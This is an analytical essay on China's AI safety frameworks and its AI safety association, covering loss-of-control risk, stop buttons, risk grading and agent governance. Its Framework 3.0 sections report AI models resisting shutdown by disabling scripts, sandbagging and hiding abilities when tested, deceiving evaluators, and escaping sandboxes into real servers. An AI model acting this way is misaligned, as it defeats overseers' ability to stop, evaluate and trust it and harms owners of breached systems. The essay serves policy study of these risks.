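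Regular testing is useful only if the tests are good, and in 2025 that was far from certain. Sheehan and Singer considered TC260's call for an AI safety assessment system particularly notable because China wants to make its most advanced AI safer without heavy regulation and will need good evaluations to do so. But they judged that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere and that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind American work. Tests every few months could also miss a sudden change like the "leap" in TC260's scenario. Developers would do better to test whenever a model gains new abilities or tools, as well as on a fixed schedule.

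Emergency response was already part of Framework 1.0. The 2025 life-cycle guidelines give more practical advice for the time before an emergency, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities and logging what a system does. Geopolitechs also lists shared risk databases among the governance measures, and Sheehan and Singer note calls for countries to share information about AI threats as they emerge. Information sharing may matter most for the runaway scenario, because if one laboratory saw a model try to copy itself, every other laboratory with a similar model would want to know the same day.

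### Can a stop button stop a system that resists?

A stop button works only if somebody notices the problem and presses the button in time, the command reaches the system, the system cannot block it, and no other copy is running elsewhere.

TC260's scenario threatens nearly all of these. Self-replication would produce the other copies, and external resources would give them somewhere to run. A system that seeks power might obtain the administrator rights that the button depends on. After a sudden leap, the operator might have very little time to react, and a system that hid its errors could shorten that time further.

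A year later, TC260's Framework 3.0 cited industry reports that models had resisted shutdown by altering or disabling a shutdown script and continuing to work after a user told them to stop. In such cases, the stop mechanism is software that the model can access. "One-click control" describes how easily a person can give the order to stop, not whether the system can interfere with it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares the Chinese measures with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button. It also says Framework 2.0 "mandates" circuit breakers and one-click control, which is wrong because the framework is a guidance document. The paper cites advice from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. In a case study of the AI agent OpenClaw, IMDA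 recommends that kill switches run on a control plane separate from the agent, where the agent cannot tamper with them. For example, the operator of the underlying servers could cut off the agent's computing power without relying on any program that the agent can edit.

A separate switch deals with interference, but it can give a developer one-click control only over its own service, not over copies on other people's machines. This is a particular problem for models with open weights, whose files anyone can download and run. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 has the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models, including the warning that criminals could more easily train malicious ones. The only matching countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

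A stop button is still worth having because most near-term failures will involve systems that do not resist at all, such as a trading program that places absurd orders or an agent that misunderstands its instructions. Even a system that would resist may not yet have the access or skill to succeed. In the full loss-of-control scenario, though, the button is useful mainly before the system has copied itself or gained power over its surroundings. After that, people would have to rely on value alignment, which Framework 2.0 includes to keep systems from trying to resist, and nobody had a dependable method for it.

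### Grading the risk

TC260 intended safeguards to vary between AI systems. Framework 1.0 had introduced grading for AI systems, and the 2025 edition adds a scheme for grading their risks by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale on which people use it. SESEC gives the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes "classified and graded regulation" as an established Chinese approach, so regulators would have found the method familiar.

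The application scenario would raise the risk of a hypothetical AI agent that helps run an electricity grid, because a wrong decision could cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Its level of intelligence would depend mainly on what it can do by itself. The risk is lower if it only forecasts demand and an engineer makes every decision than if it plans and carries out switching operations alone. The scale might be one industrial park or a whole province.

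On these facts, a forecasting tool for the industrial park might be a moderate risk. An agent authorised to switch power lines across a province would probably be at least a major risk, and perhaps an extremely serious one if its mistakes could spread to neighbouring grids. The operator could lower the risk without changing the model by requiring an engineer to approve each switching operation or by limiting the agent to one district. It could then match the safeguards to the grade, using ordinary monitoring for the forecasting tool and a separate, regularly tested emergency stop for an agent that acts alone.

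These grades are plausible guesses, because there is no rule for combining the three factors into a level. Somebody still has to decide whether very large scale can make up for low intelligence, or whether one alarming factor is enough. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme relatively high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expected others to fill in the details. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, and it called on sector regulators to adapt the scheme to their own fields.

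The scheme suits AI used in the power grid much better than the scenario of a sudden leap. Two of its three factors concern how people use a system. A model that a company is still testing has no users and no sector, so unless the standard gives enough weight to intelligence alone, the model could receive a modest grade even if it were the most capable in the world. Scale is also an awkward measure for a system that might copy itself, because the operator would no longer control the number of copies.

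### Has existential risk entered Chinese policy?

Hong considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in the document. In a Chinese-language commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he writes that Framework 2.0 brought the "existential risks" of AI "into policy considerations". His two examples are the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

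Hong's use of "existential" thus covers both misuse by people and runaway AI, so his claim would be partly true even without the scenario about control. "Policy considerations" means only that officials and their advisers now take the subject into account, which falls short of passing a law about it. Hong is right in this sense, because the drafters put human survival into a principle, placed human control at the head of an appendix and proposed measures for extreme situations.

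It is harder to say how much this mattered to the leadership. Sheehan and Singer treat expert commentaries as useful evidence of how influential scholars understand the framework, but an imperfect guide to later regulation. They judged that China still gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. Binding Chinese rules had so far concentrated on content, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a study by Zhu and colleagues that found the same emphasis.

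The leadership nevertheless has a reason to take loss of control seriously that does not depend on foreign debates about extinction. As Sheehan and Singer observe, AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A government that works so hard to manage information and technology is unlikely to want a system that nobody can manage. This makes it less likely that the new principle was only for show, though it does not prove that the leadership shared Hong's concern in 2025.

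### Written for Chinese regulators or for foreign governments?

How much the new principle shows about Chinese intentions depends partly on whom TC260 wrote it for. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreigners, the language about human survival may be diplomacy, but a text written for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies is more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think and what rules they expect to write.

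Several passages concern international governance. The drafters state that one aim of the first edition was to promote consensus among governments. Geopolitechs notes that the drafters want to develop global AI rules through the United Nations, the G20, APEC and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In the official announcement, a representative of CNCERT-CC, the emergency response centre, hoped for a governance model that "transcends borders, sectors, and industries".

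Chinese media emphasized the framework's international side even more. Lin presented the framework as a sign of China's commitment to multilateral cooperation. Hong wrote in China Daily that it brings China closer to international norms, and compared its rules on labelling AI-generated content with American and European approaches. Both articles are in English, and their writers had an obvious reason to stress what would interest foreigners, so the articles are better evidence of how China promoted the framework than of why TC260 wrote it.

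The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Framework 2.0 with other non-binding guidance on general-purpose AI, including a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The framework therefore reached foreign experts, whether or not its drafters intended it to.

The evidence for a domestic purpose comes more from what Chinese institutions did with the framework. Standards followed the first edition, and TC260 asked for help with the grading standard almost as soon as it had released the second edition. At the UN meetings in the week after the launch, China presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" instead of the framework. The initiative encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does. If the framework had been intended chiefly for diplomats, those meetings would have been an obvious place to present it.

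Another domestic explanation, from Geopolitechs, is that the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and the yearly frameworks let it keep its influence over the field in the meantime. Chinese companies also have reasons to pay attention. When the third edition came out in 2026, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that firms that voluntarily follow such guidance would earn more trust from consumers and users.

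Sheehan and Singer consider the framework primarily domestic. They think it lets China lead by example abroad with a detailed "Chinese approach", but does not prepare for any particular international agreement. The grading scheme is perhaps the best support for their judgement, because a Chinese power regulator could start adapting it at once, while a diplomat would have little use for it.

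## The 2026 framework: loss of control in systems that already exist

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. In the first two editions, it wrote only that runaway AI "cannot be ruled out". In the third, it cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real computer systems. It still treats a complete escape from human control as a possibility.

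In the preface, TC260 says that in a year AI had moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and that work assistants and phones with built-in agents had brought it to ordinary users. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have deleted a file or sent a payment. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the English version of an interview about the three editions, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the separate treatment of agents and robots a "structural shift", because what agents do in virtual space now has effects in the physical world.

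### A self-accelerating trend

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people should watch closely whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which is then more useful for building the next generation. A model might write training code for its successor, or design and run experiments to find the best training method. If each generation also arrives sooner than the one before, progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers stays the same.

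TC260 states the trend as a fact but presents the outcome as an open question. Thorbecke (2026) maintains this distinction in the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, but the list of key facts above the column combines the two into a trend that "could exceed human control", a stronger claim than the Chinese text supports.

The sentence also concerns a different kind of loss of control from the 2024 scenario, in which an AI system competes with people. The concern is that people may lose control of the speed and direction of a whole technology. This could happen even if every model obeyed its operators, because the field could still move faster than the people who test and regulate it. The Tsinghua glossary's two dimensions of *shikong*, systems that do not run as intended and people who can no longer manage a system, do not really cover this case.

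In 2025, TC260 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to its scenario without giving a cause. Recursive self-improvement could also explain this leap, since a large jump between two models is easier to imagine if AI does most of the work on its own successor. TC260 does not make this connection in the preface.

The framework also gives no evidence for the trend there. Its wording could describe a coding assistant that saves researchers a few hours a week or a system that redesigns itself without human involvement, and these call for very different degrees of alarm. The drafters may have had Chinese research in mind as well as American warnings. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it.

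"Attention and vigilance" is also a vague instruction. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports that a speaker at a national computing conference in October 2026 proposed a more specific rule, that AI may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution. A person would then have to sign off before an improved model replaced the old one. This seems sensible, but the approval is useful only if the person can understand the changes in the time available, and one worry in the preface is that people will not keep up.

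### From one clause to all three classes

In 2024 the runaway scenario was one clause at the end of the application risks, and in 2025 TC260 moved it to the derivative risks. Framework 3.0 includes related dangers in all three classes of risk.

| Where | Class | What may go wrong | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1(d) | Inherent | A model takes permissions or resources without authorisation, deceives testers or refuses instructions | The model's pursuit of a task |
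| 2.2.1 | Application | An agent exceeds its authority, misreads its task or goes off course | Poor design, changed conditions or an attacker |
| 2.2.2(d) | Application | Trouble in one robot spreads through a group | A malfunction, flawed coordination, unplanned group behaviour or infiltration |
| 2.2.3(c) | Application | An agent attacks a computer system that nobody told it to attack | The agent's pursuit of a legitimate task |
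| Opening of section 2 | Derivative | AI escapes human control | AI's wider effects as a technology that imitates and extends human intelligence |

TC260's confidence varies between these passages. The boxes accompanying two of the clauses describe behaviour that has already occurred, while the clauses themselves mostly describe what "may" happen. For escape from human control, TC260 writes "may even" (甚至可能), which marks it as the extreme case.

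Moving loss of control into the inherent class is probably the most important change. TC260 attributes inherent risks to defects and weaknesses in the technology, and lists separate countermeasures for them in section 3.1. The 2026 edition therefore puts a model that deceives its testers on the same list as one that invents facts or leaks personal data, as a problem for developers to address. A developer reading the 2024 edition could regard runaway AI as a distant ethical question for society.

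### Behaviour that deviates from expectations

Clause 2.1.1(d) has the mild title "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even actively deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

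Much of this clause comes from the 2024 scenario. It repeats the first of the scenario's five steps, "autonomously obtaining external resources", almost unchanged, adding "without authorisation". It replaces "external power" (权力) with the more technical "system permissions" (权限), which an engineer can list and audit. Refusing instructions is a milder, observable version of contending with humans for control. The clause leaves out self-replication and self-awareness.

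The 2024 clause gave no motive, but TC260 now says the model does these things "to complete a task or goal". That explanation is close to the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, but a standards engineer could accept it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

Clause 2.1.1(b) gives part of the technical explanation, saying that a model does not properly internalise safety rules if developers do too little alignment during training. TC260 sees problems with both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With an open model, anyone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

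As in 2024, a search for *shikong* would miss the most relevant clause. The word appears in principle 1.5 and in the clause on groups of robots, but not in 2.1.1(d) or the box attached to it.

### Agents that exceed their authority

TC260 divides the risks of agents in 2.2.1 into four kinds. A hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices could run into all of them:

- **Identity and permissions.** The company lets the agent pay any amount to anyone, or a thief steals its credentials.
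- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent takes "settle what we owe" to include bills that the company disputes.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with the service that looks up bank details, so the money goes to the wrong account.
- **Memory.** The agent stores the false account number and uses it again every month.

Most of these are ordinary security failures, and several require an attacker. They count as loss of control in the broad sense of *shikong* because the agent no longer does what its owner intends, but the agent isn't resisting anyone.

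Chinese experts disagree about whether attackers are the main problem. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at the financial technology company Ant Group, told the October conference that security specialists never worry about how bad an agent is. In his view, agents are clever but naive, and outsiders can easily mislead them through the databases and tools they rely on. He also said that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous to define the exact limits of their authority.

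Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, is more concerned about agents that nobody has misled. In CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), he argues that models learn from internet data how people under pressure resort to unethical methods, and that developers have not taught the models well enough that such methods are unacceptable. An agent may therefore do something intolerable without intending harm, which Zeng calls the real risk.

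The disagreement affects what a company should do first. If Wei is right, it should check everything the agent reads and every tool it uses. If Zeng is right, an agent can cause damage even with clean inputs, and the problem has to be fixed in training. TC260 covers Wei's concern in 2.2.1 and Zeng's in 2.1.1(d) without choosing between them. Narrow permissions would help in either case because they limit what the agent can do.

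A case from the same conference is hard to place in TC260's scheme. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, said one of his students had asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. No attacker was involved, and the instruction seems to have been clear. China Youth Daily concludes that an agent may break through set limits even when it is isolated. But it is unclear from Xu's account whether the agent broke out of the sandbox or the student's setup had never confined it. If the setup had never confined it, the problem would be a badly configured permission, the most ordinary item in 2.2.1.

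### Robots in groups

Clause 2.2.2(d) covers robots and other machines that work together in warehouses, traffic systems, unmanned swarms and factories. TC260 says a group can fail if one machine goes out of control, the coordination rules have a flaw, the group behaves in ways nobody designed, or an attacker infiltrates it. A local fault may then grow into a failure of the whole system.

*Shikong* has its everyday meaning here, as when a car skids out of control. The clause is much closer to the 2024 clause on failures in traditional sectors than to concerns about AI that seeks power. But a group of robots can be harder to stop safely than a single one. If a warehouse robot stops in an aisle, for example, fifty others might reroute into the same corridor. Each of the fifty is following its rules correctly, so there is no faulty machine to switch off, and stopping a few more may make the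 jam worse. A stop button has to work on the whole group, and its designers need to know beforehand how to stop it safely.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Clause 2.2.3(c), on cyberattacks, goes further than the rest of the application class. TC260 writes that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack on its own, and carry out the attack itself. In serious cases, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

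TC260 says at the start of section 2 that application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI. In this clause the task is legitimate and nobody has misused AI, so it fits its class no better than the runaway scenario did in 2024. TC260 probably placed it after two clauses on how AI helps attackers and leaves defenders behind because the consequences are similar. A hospital whose records are under attack needs much the same defences whether a criminal or an agent started the attack.

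The word "intention" (意图) is also stronger than the evidence requires. The clause still makes sense if "intention" means only that an attack became part of the agent's plan, not that the agent had the humanlike intent Hu Naying warned against inferring.

### What the two boxes cite

Two boxes of supporting material turn these clauses from forecasts into descriptions. The first, on unexpected autonomous behaviour, accompanies 2.1.1(d). Citing industry reports, TC260 describes three things that individual models have done:

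- continued working after a user told them to shut down, and interfered with the shutdown
- recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result
- left an isolated test environment to improve their score, and broken into real systems outside it

The second box accompanies the clause on autonomous attacks. TC260 writes that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own, got past the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks. It says faulty reasoning can turn directly into real operations when constraints on the model's behaviour are weak, isolation is poor and real-time monitoring is inadequate. A developer can improve all three.

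TC260 names no company, model or date in the first box. The last case in the box closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's servers, but the match is an inference, and other incidents could also fit. Fang (2026), in *AI 智能体失控风险*, an Economic Observer article published three weeks before the framework, mentions an April test record from Anthropic and incidents that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. In these cases too, agents had broken out of sandboxes and reached the real internet.

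A week after TC260 published its account, a United Nations scientific panel on AI reviewed the July incident in its first thematic brief. According to CCTV News, the panel found that the agent had also deceived evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating, without human instruction at any step. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told CCTV that people could now investigate real cases of risks once known mainly from scenarios. The boxes reflect the same change, but people can't investigate a case if the description omits whose model was involved.

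The same broadcast covered an incident that shows why names and dates matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a health insurance statistics website run by the Australian government and opened files that were not public. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI reported this only on 10 September, in an email to a public address, so Australian officials could not respond before then.

The three behaviours in the first box are not equally strong evidence of loss of control. A model that keeps working after being asked to stop may be trying to avoid shutdown, or it may be handling conflicting instructions badly. Readers can't tell which from TC260's summary. A break-in to an outside company's servers is easier to judge because it has a victim and the damage doesn't depend on what the model was "trying" to do.

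Hiding ability in tests may be the most awkward of the three for a regulator. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt AI, yet its own approach depends on evaluation. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework, described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks.

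Three layers protect well against a company that cheats, but much less well against a model that recognises tests, because it could change its behaviour for the regulator's tests just as it did for its developer's. Li also wants testers to keep changing the content, scope and setting of their tests, which should make the tests harder to recognise. Monitoring models in real use would help too, because any difference from their behaviour in tests would show there. Even the ordinary tests are incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking.

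### Is this a Chinese problem yet?

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved American models, so a Chinese company might conclude that the boxes describe a problem it does not have. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, asked whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks", though he also acknowledged that balance was needed.

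Thorbecke gives reasons to doubt that China has that much time. The American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Chinese companies are also investing heavily in agents. This evidence is scattered, and none of it is as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face. But it is enough to make Xu's suggestion look like a poor plan, because a company that speeds up until it feels the risk will have the dangerous model before it has the safeguards.

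Thorbecke also remarks that the framework came out in English, "clearly aimed for Western audiences". The English text is weak evidence for that, since TC260 had also published the first two editions in English. The translation is not careful either, since the contents page translates the same Chinese word for the third class of risks as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

### The rewritten principle

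Principle 1.5 still covers trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, but its emphasis has changed. Commentators on the 2025 edition explained it in terms of runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. In the 2026 edition, TC260 opens the principle by calling for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control over agents' behaviour". The phrase about human survival and development now appears in principle 1.1, where TC260 asks for timely measures against risks to the public, national security and humanity.

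This change appears to divide existential risk and control between two principles rather than abandon existential risk. Human survival has moved to the first principle, while the principle on control now refers to agents, a type of product that companies are selling. Regulators can inspect "agents' behaviour", whereas the earlier wording, "the evolution of AI", gave them nothing specific to inspect.

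The new principle also calls for China to develop laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. China had already issued separate guidelines on agents in May 2026. The principle ends with the demand from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that AI always remain under human control. TC260 now connects that demand to a particular risk and lists measures for dealing with the risk, but it sets no deadlines and names no responsible bodies.

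In the introduction to the principles, TC260 also calls for active study of "consensus guidelines" for responding to catastrophic AI risks. This is much weaker than calling for their adoption. "Catastrophic" (灾难性) is a blunt word for a Chinese standards body, but TC260 does not define it there, and it could cover an engineered pandemic or a national blackout as easily as runaway AI.

The same introduction makes the promotion of innovation the "first priority", so the call for shared guidelines does not imply support for slowing AI down. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia as saying that month that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. TC260 looks to international cooperation instead, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as one place for it.

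### Sandboxes, grades and appendices

The word "sandbox" has two meanings in Framework 3.0. In the second box, it is a closed-off computing environment that should keep a model away from real systems. In principle 1.1, it is a regulatory arrangement that lets companies try new technology with official supervision and some tolerance for mistakes. A company could be in a regulatory sandbox while its agent had full access to the internet. Tolerance for mistakes is reasonable for a new customer service tool, but it is much harder to justify for a test in which an escaped agent could harm people who never agreed to take part.

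TC260 still grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and devotes the first appendix to grading. Several of the incidents in the boxes happened during testing, and the grading scheme was already a poor fit for that stage in 2025. Wen says the level of protection should match the specific risks that appear during innovation. For a model in testing, that would mean giving much more weight to its abilities than to its market.

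The longest appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework", takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading and two for the one on the principles of trustworthy AI. In the body of the document, the derivative risks and their countermeasures together take up only about three pages. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the drafters put most of their effort into systems that companies already sell.

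The third appendix keeps its 2025 title, "Fundamental principles for trustworthy AI". In 2025, TC260 asked there for humans to keep the final say, which is hardest to ensure with the agents in the second appendix.

Experts at the October conference suggested more practical ways to control agents. The speaker who wanted people to approve AI's self-improvement proposed three other rules: AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals, use resources but not expand them, and call tools but not widen its own permissions. Software outside the agent could enforce the last two. The first rule is harder to enforce because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably.

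Yu Rui, of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, proposed giving agents digital identities so that investigators could trace their actions. Yu pointed out that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the people, organisations or platforms behind it must. An identity system would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know at first who was attacking it, according to a Fudan University researcher on CCTV. It would help less against an agent that had stolen someone else's credentials, which TC260 lists first among the risks of agents.

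### The three editions compared

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cannot be ruled out" that AI will contend with humans for control | The same, after a possible "leap" in intelligence; a new principle on preventing loss of control | AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend; models may deceive testers and refuse instructions; AI "may even" escape human control |
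| Place in the classification | Last of the application risks, under ethics | Derivative risks | Inherent, application and derivative risks |
| Evidence cited | None | Faster progress than expected | Industry reports and tests, without names: resisting shutdown, hiding ability, leaving test environments |
| Main countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final say, circuit breakers, one-click control, regular tests | Laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response; an appendix on managing the risks of agents |

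## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body China has put forward for talks with foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked research centres, and is separate from TC260, which writes China's list of AI risks. Several scientists prominent in the association have warned for years that people could lose control of AI. The association itself has called for early warning of catastrophic risks and for "controllable" AI, but its main public statements do not name loss of control.

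### Left out of the first network

A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the summit's declaration, which promised support for an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to build a network of their AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that Chinese representatives attended but China did not join that agreement.

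The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

DigiChina thinks the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. Evidence in Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* casts doubt on whether it was the main one. Kenya and Australia were both invited although neither had an institute at the time, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. Politics probably mattered at least as much. According to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, the Chinese delegation to the February 2025 summit saw the network as a Western effort to standardise the testing of AI models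 without China.

Some Chinese scientists had wanted an institute of their own for months. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commented on it. In July two prominent computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, called for one. Later that month the Party leadership announced a plan for a system to supervise AI safety, which some observers took as a sign that an institute would follow.

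Elmgren and Guest suggest three reasons why China didn't quickly found an AI safety institute. Chinese institutions were competing to run it. China would also be copying a model that Britain and the United States invented, which fits poorly with its ambition to lead in AI governance. And it would be embarrassing to found an institute in order to join a Western-led group and then be refused entry.

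The competition was fairly open. A Shanghai body launched in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and received a visit from Britain's institute in October. Singer and colleagues also describe websites that purported to represent a Chinese national institute.

That September, Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute, showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Five months later the official body launched under that name in Chinese. DigiChina found a website from the same month that had the same Chinese name but listed no people or organisations. The official network may have grown out of Zeng's plan or may only have taken the name. Neither the Beijing institute nor its Shanghai rival is among the members listed on the association's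 website.

### The launch in Paris

The association launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. More than 150 people registered to attend and over 140,000 watched online, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. He said its purpose was to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

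In the institute's account, two foreign speakers raised loss of control. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, said that governments could deal with deepfakes and misinformation mostly at home, but that managing extreme risks such as losing control of frontier AI depended more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology. Tegmark complained that companies and governments were pursuing human-level AI without enough research on how to control it. He wanted powerful systems to pass safety tests before release, as medicines do.

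The Chinese speakers talked about legislation, standards, applications and cooperation. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, came closest to discussing loss of control when he called for steady progress that is "safe, controllable, and free of hallucinations". The written summary may have left things out, and Yao, who also spoke, has been much blunter on other occasions, but it is the account the organisers chose to publish.

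### Network in Chinese, association in English

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts "safety" before "development", omits "research", and uses "association" instead of "network".

Singer and colleagues think the order of the words may be deliberate, with safety first for foreigners and development first for a domestic audience. This is plausible, because balancing development against *anquan* is a standing theme of Xi Jinping's. But Tsinghua's English account of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph, which weakens the case that the order was a message to foreigners.

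The change from "network" to "association" matters more, because an association normally has officers, rules and an office, and a network need not. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, found a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, so the Chinese name, "network", is more accurate. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became the body's main public advocate, used "network" in English too. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reports that she said the name was meant to stress collaboration.

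A third body, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), adds to the confusion, but it is a separate, international group of researchers. Beijing Normal University (2025) reported its inauguration and named Zeng as one of the ceremony's two chairs.

### Eight members and a university address

The association's website lists eight member institutions:

| Member | Type | Role or relevant work |
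|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University in Beijing | Provides the association's address, phone number and several leading experts |
| Peking University | University in Beijing | Has a research group on keeping AI in line with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Employed Zeng Yi at the time of the launch |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Brings Chinese and foreign researchers together |
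| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Builds large models and tests models for severe risks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Led by Andrew Yao; helped organise the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and collects companies' safety commitments |
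| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under the industry ministry | Supports industry groups, including the semiconductor association |

Singer and colleagues found that CCID, unlike the other members, had played only a small part in international AI policy. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to represent "development" among members who care more about safety.

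Neither TC260 nor the CAC is on the list. The officials who write the framework therefore work in different organisations from the experts who meet foreign institutes, and an understanding between a foreign institute and the association does not include the regulator. The two groups can still exchange ideas, since leading laboratories and universities contributed to the 2025 framework.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network in practice. Yao and Xue both run institutes there, and Fu leads its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which published the glossary that separates the two halves of *shikong*. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and that university presidents are generally Party officials. Tsinghua also has long experience with foreign partners. A university affiliation in China is less official than a ministry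 one, but it does not imply distance from the state.

When someone in Paris asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute, she answered that many ministries, research bodies and companies were already working on the subject and that a network let all of them take part, according to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University. Singer and colleagues say a network spared the government from picking a winner. Geopolitechs raises the possibility that nobody was in charge of AI safety and that the government had not made up its mind. Given the contest of 2024, these last two explanations seem stronger than Fu's, and both could be true.

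### Support from which part of the government?

From the beginning, the founders claimed government support without naming a ministry. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) described the association as "semi-governmental".

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Huo Fupeng was the first official to confirm the claim in public, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Huo directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that this agency might be the association's patron. Huo's appearance fits that guess but doesn't prove it, since officials often speak at events their agency does not sponsor.

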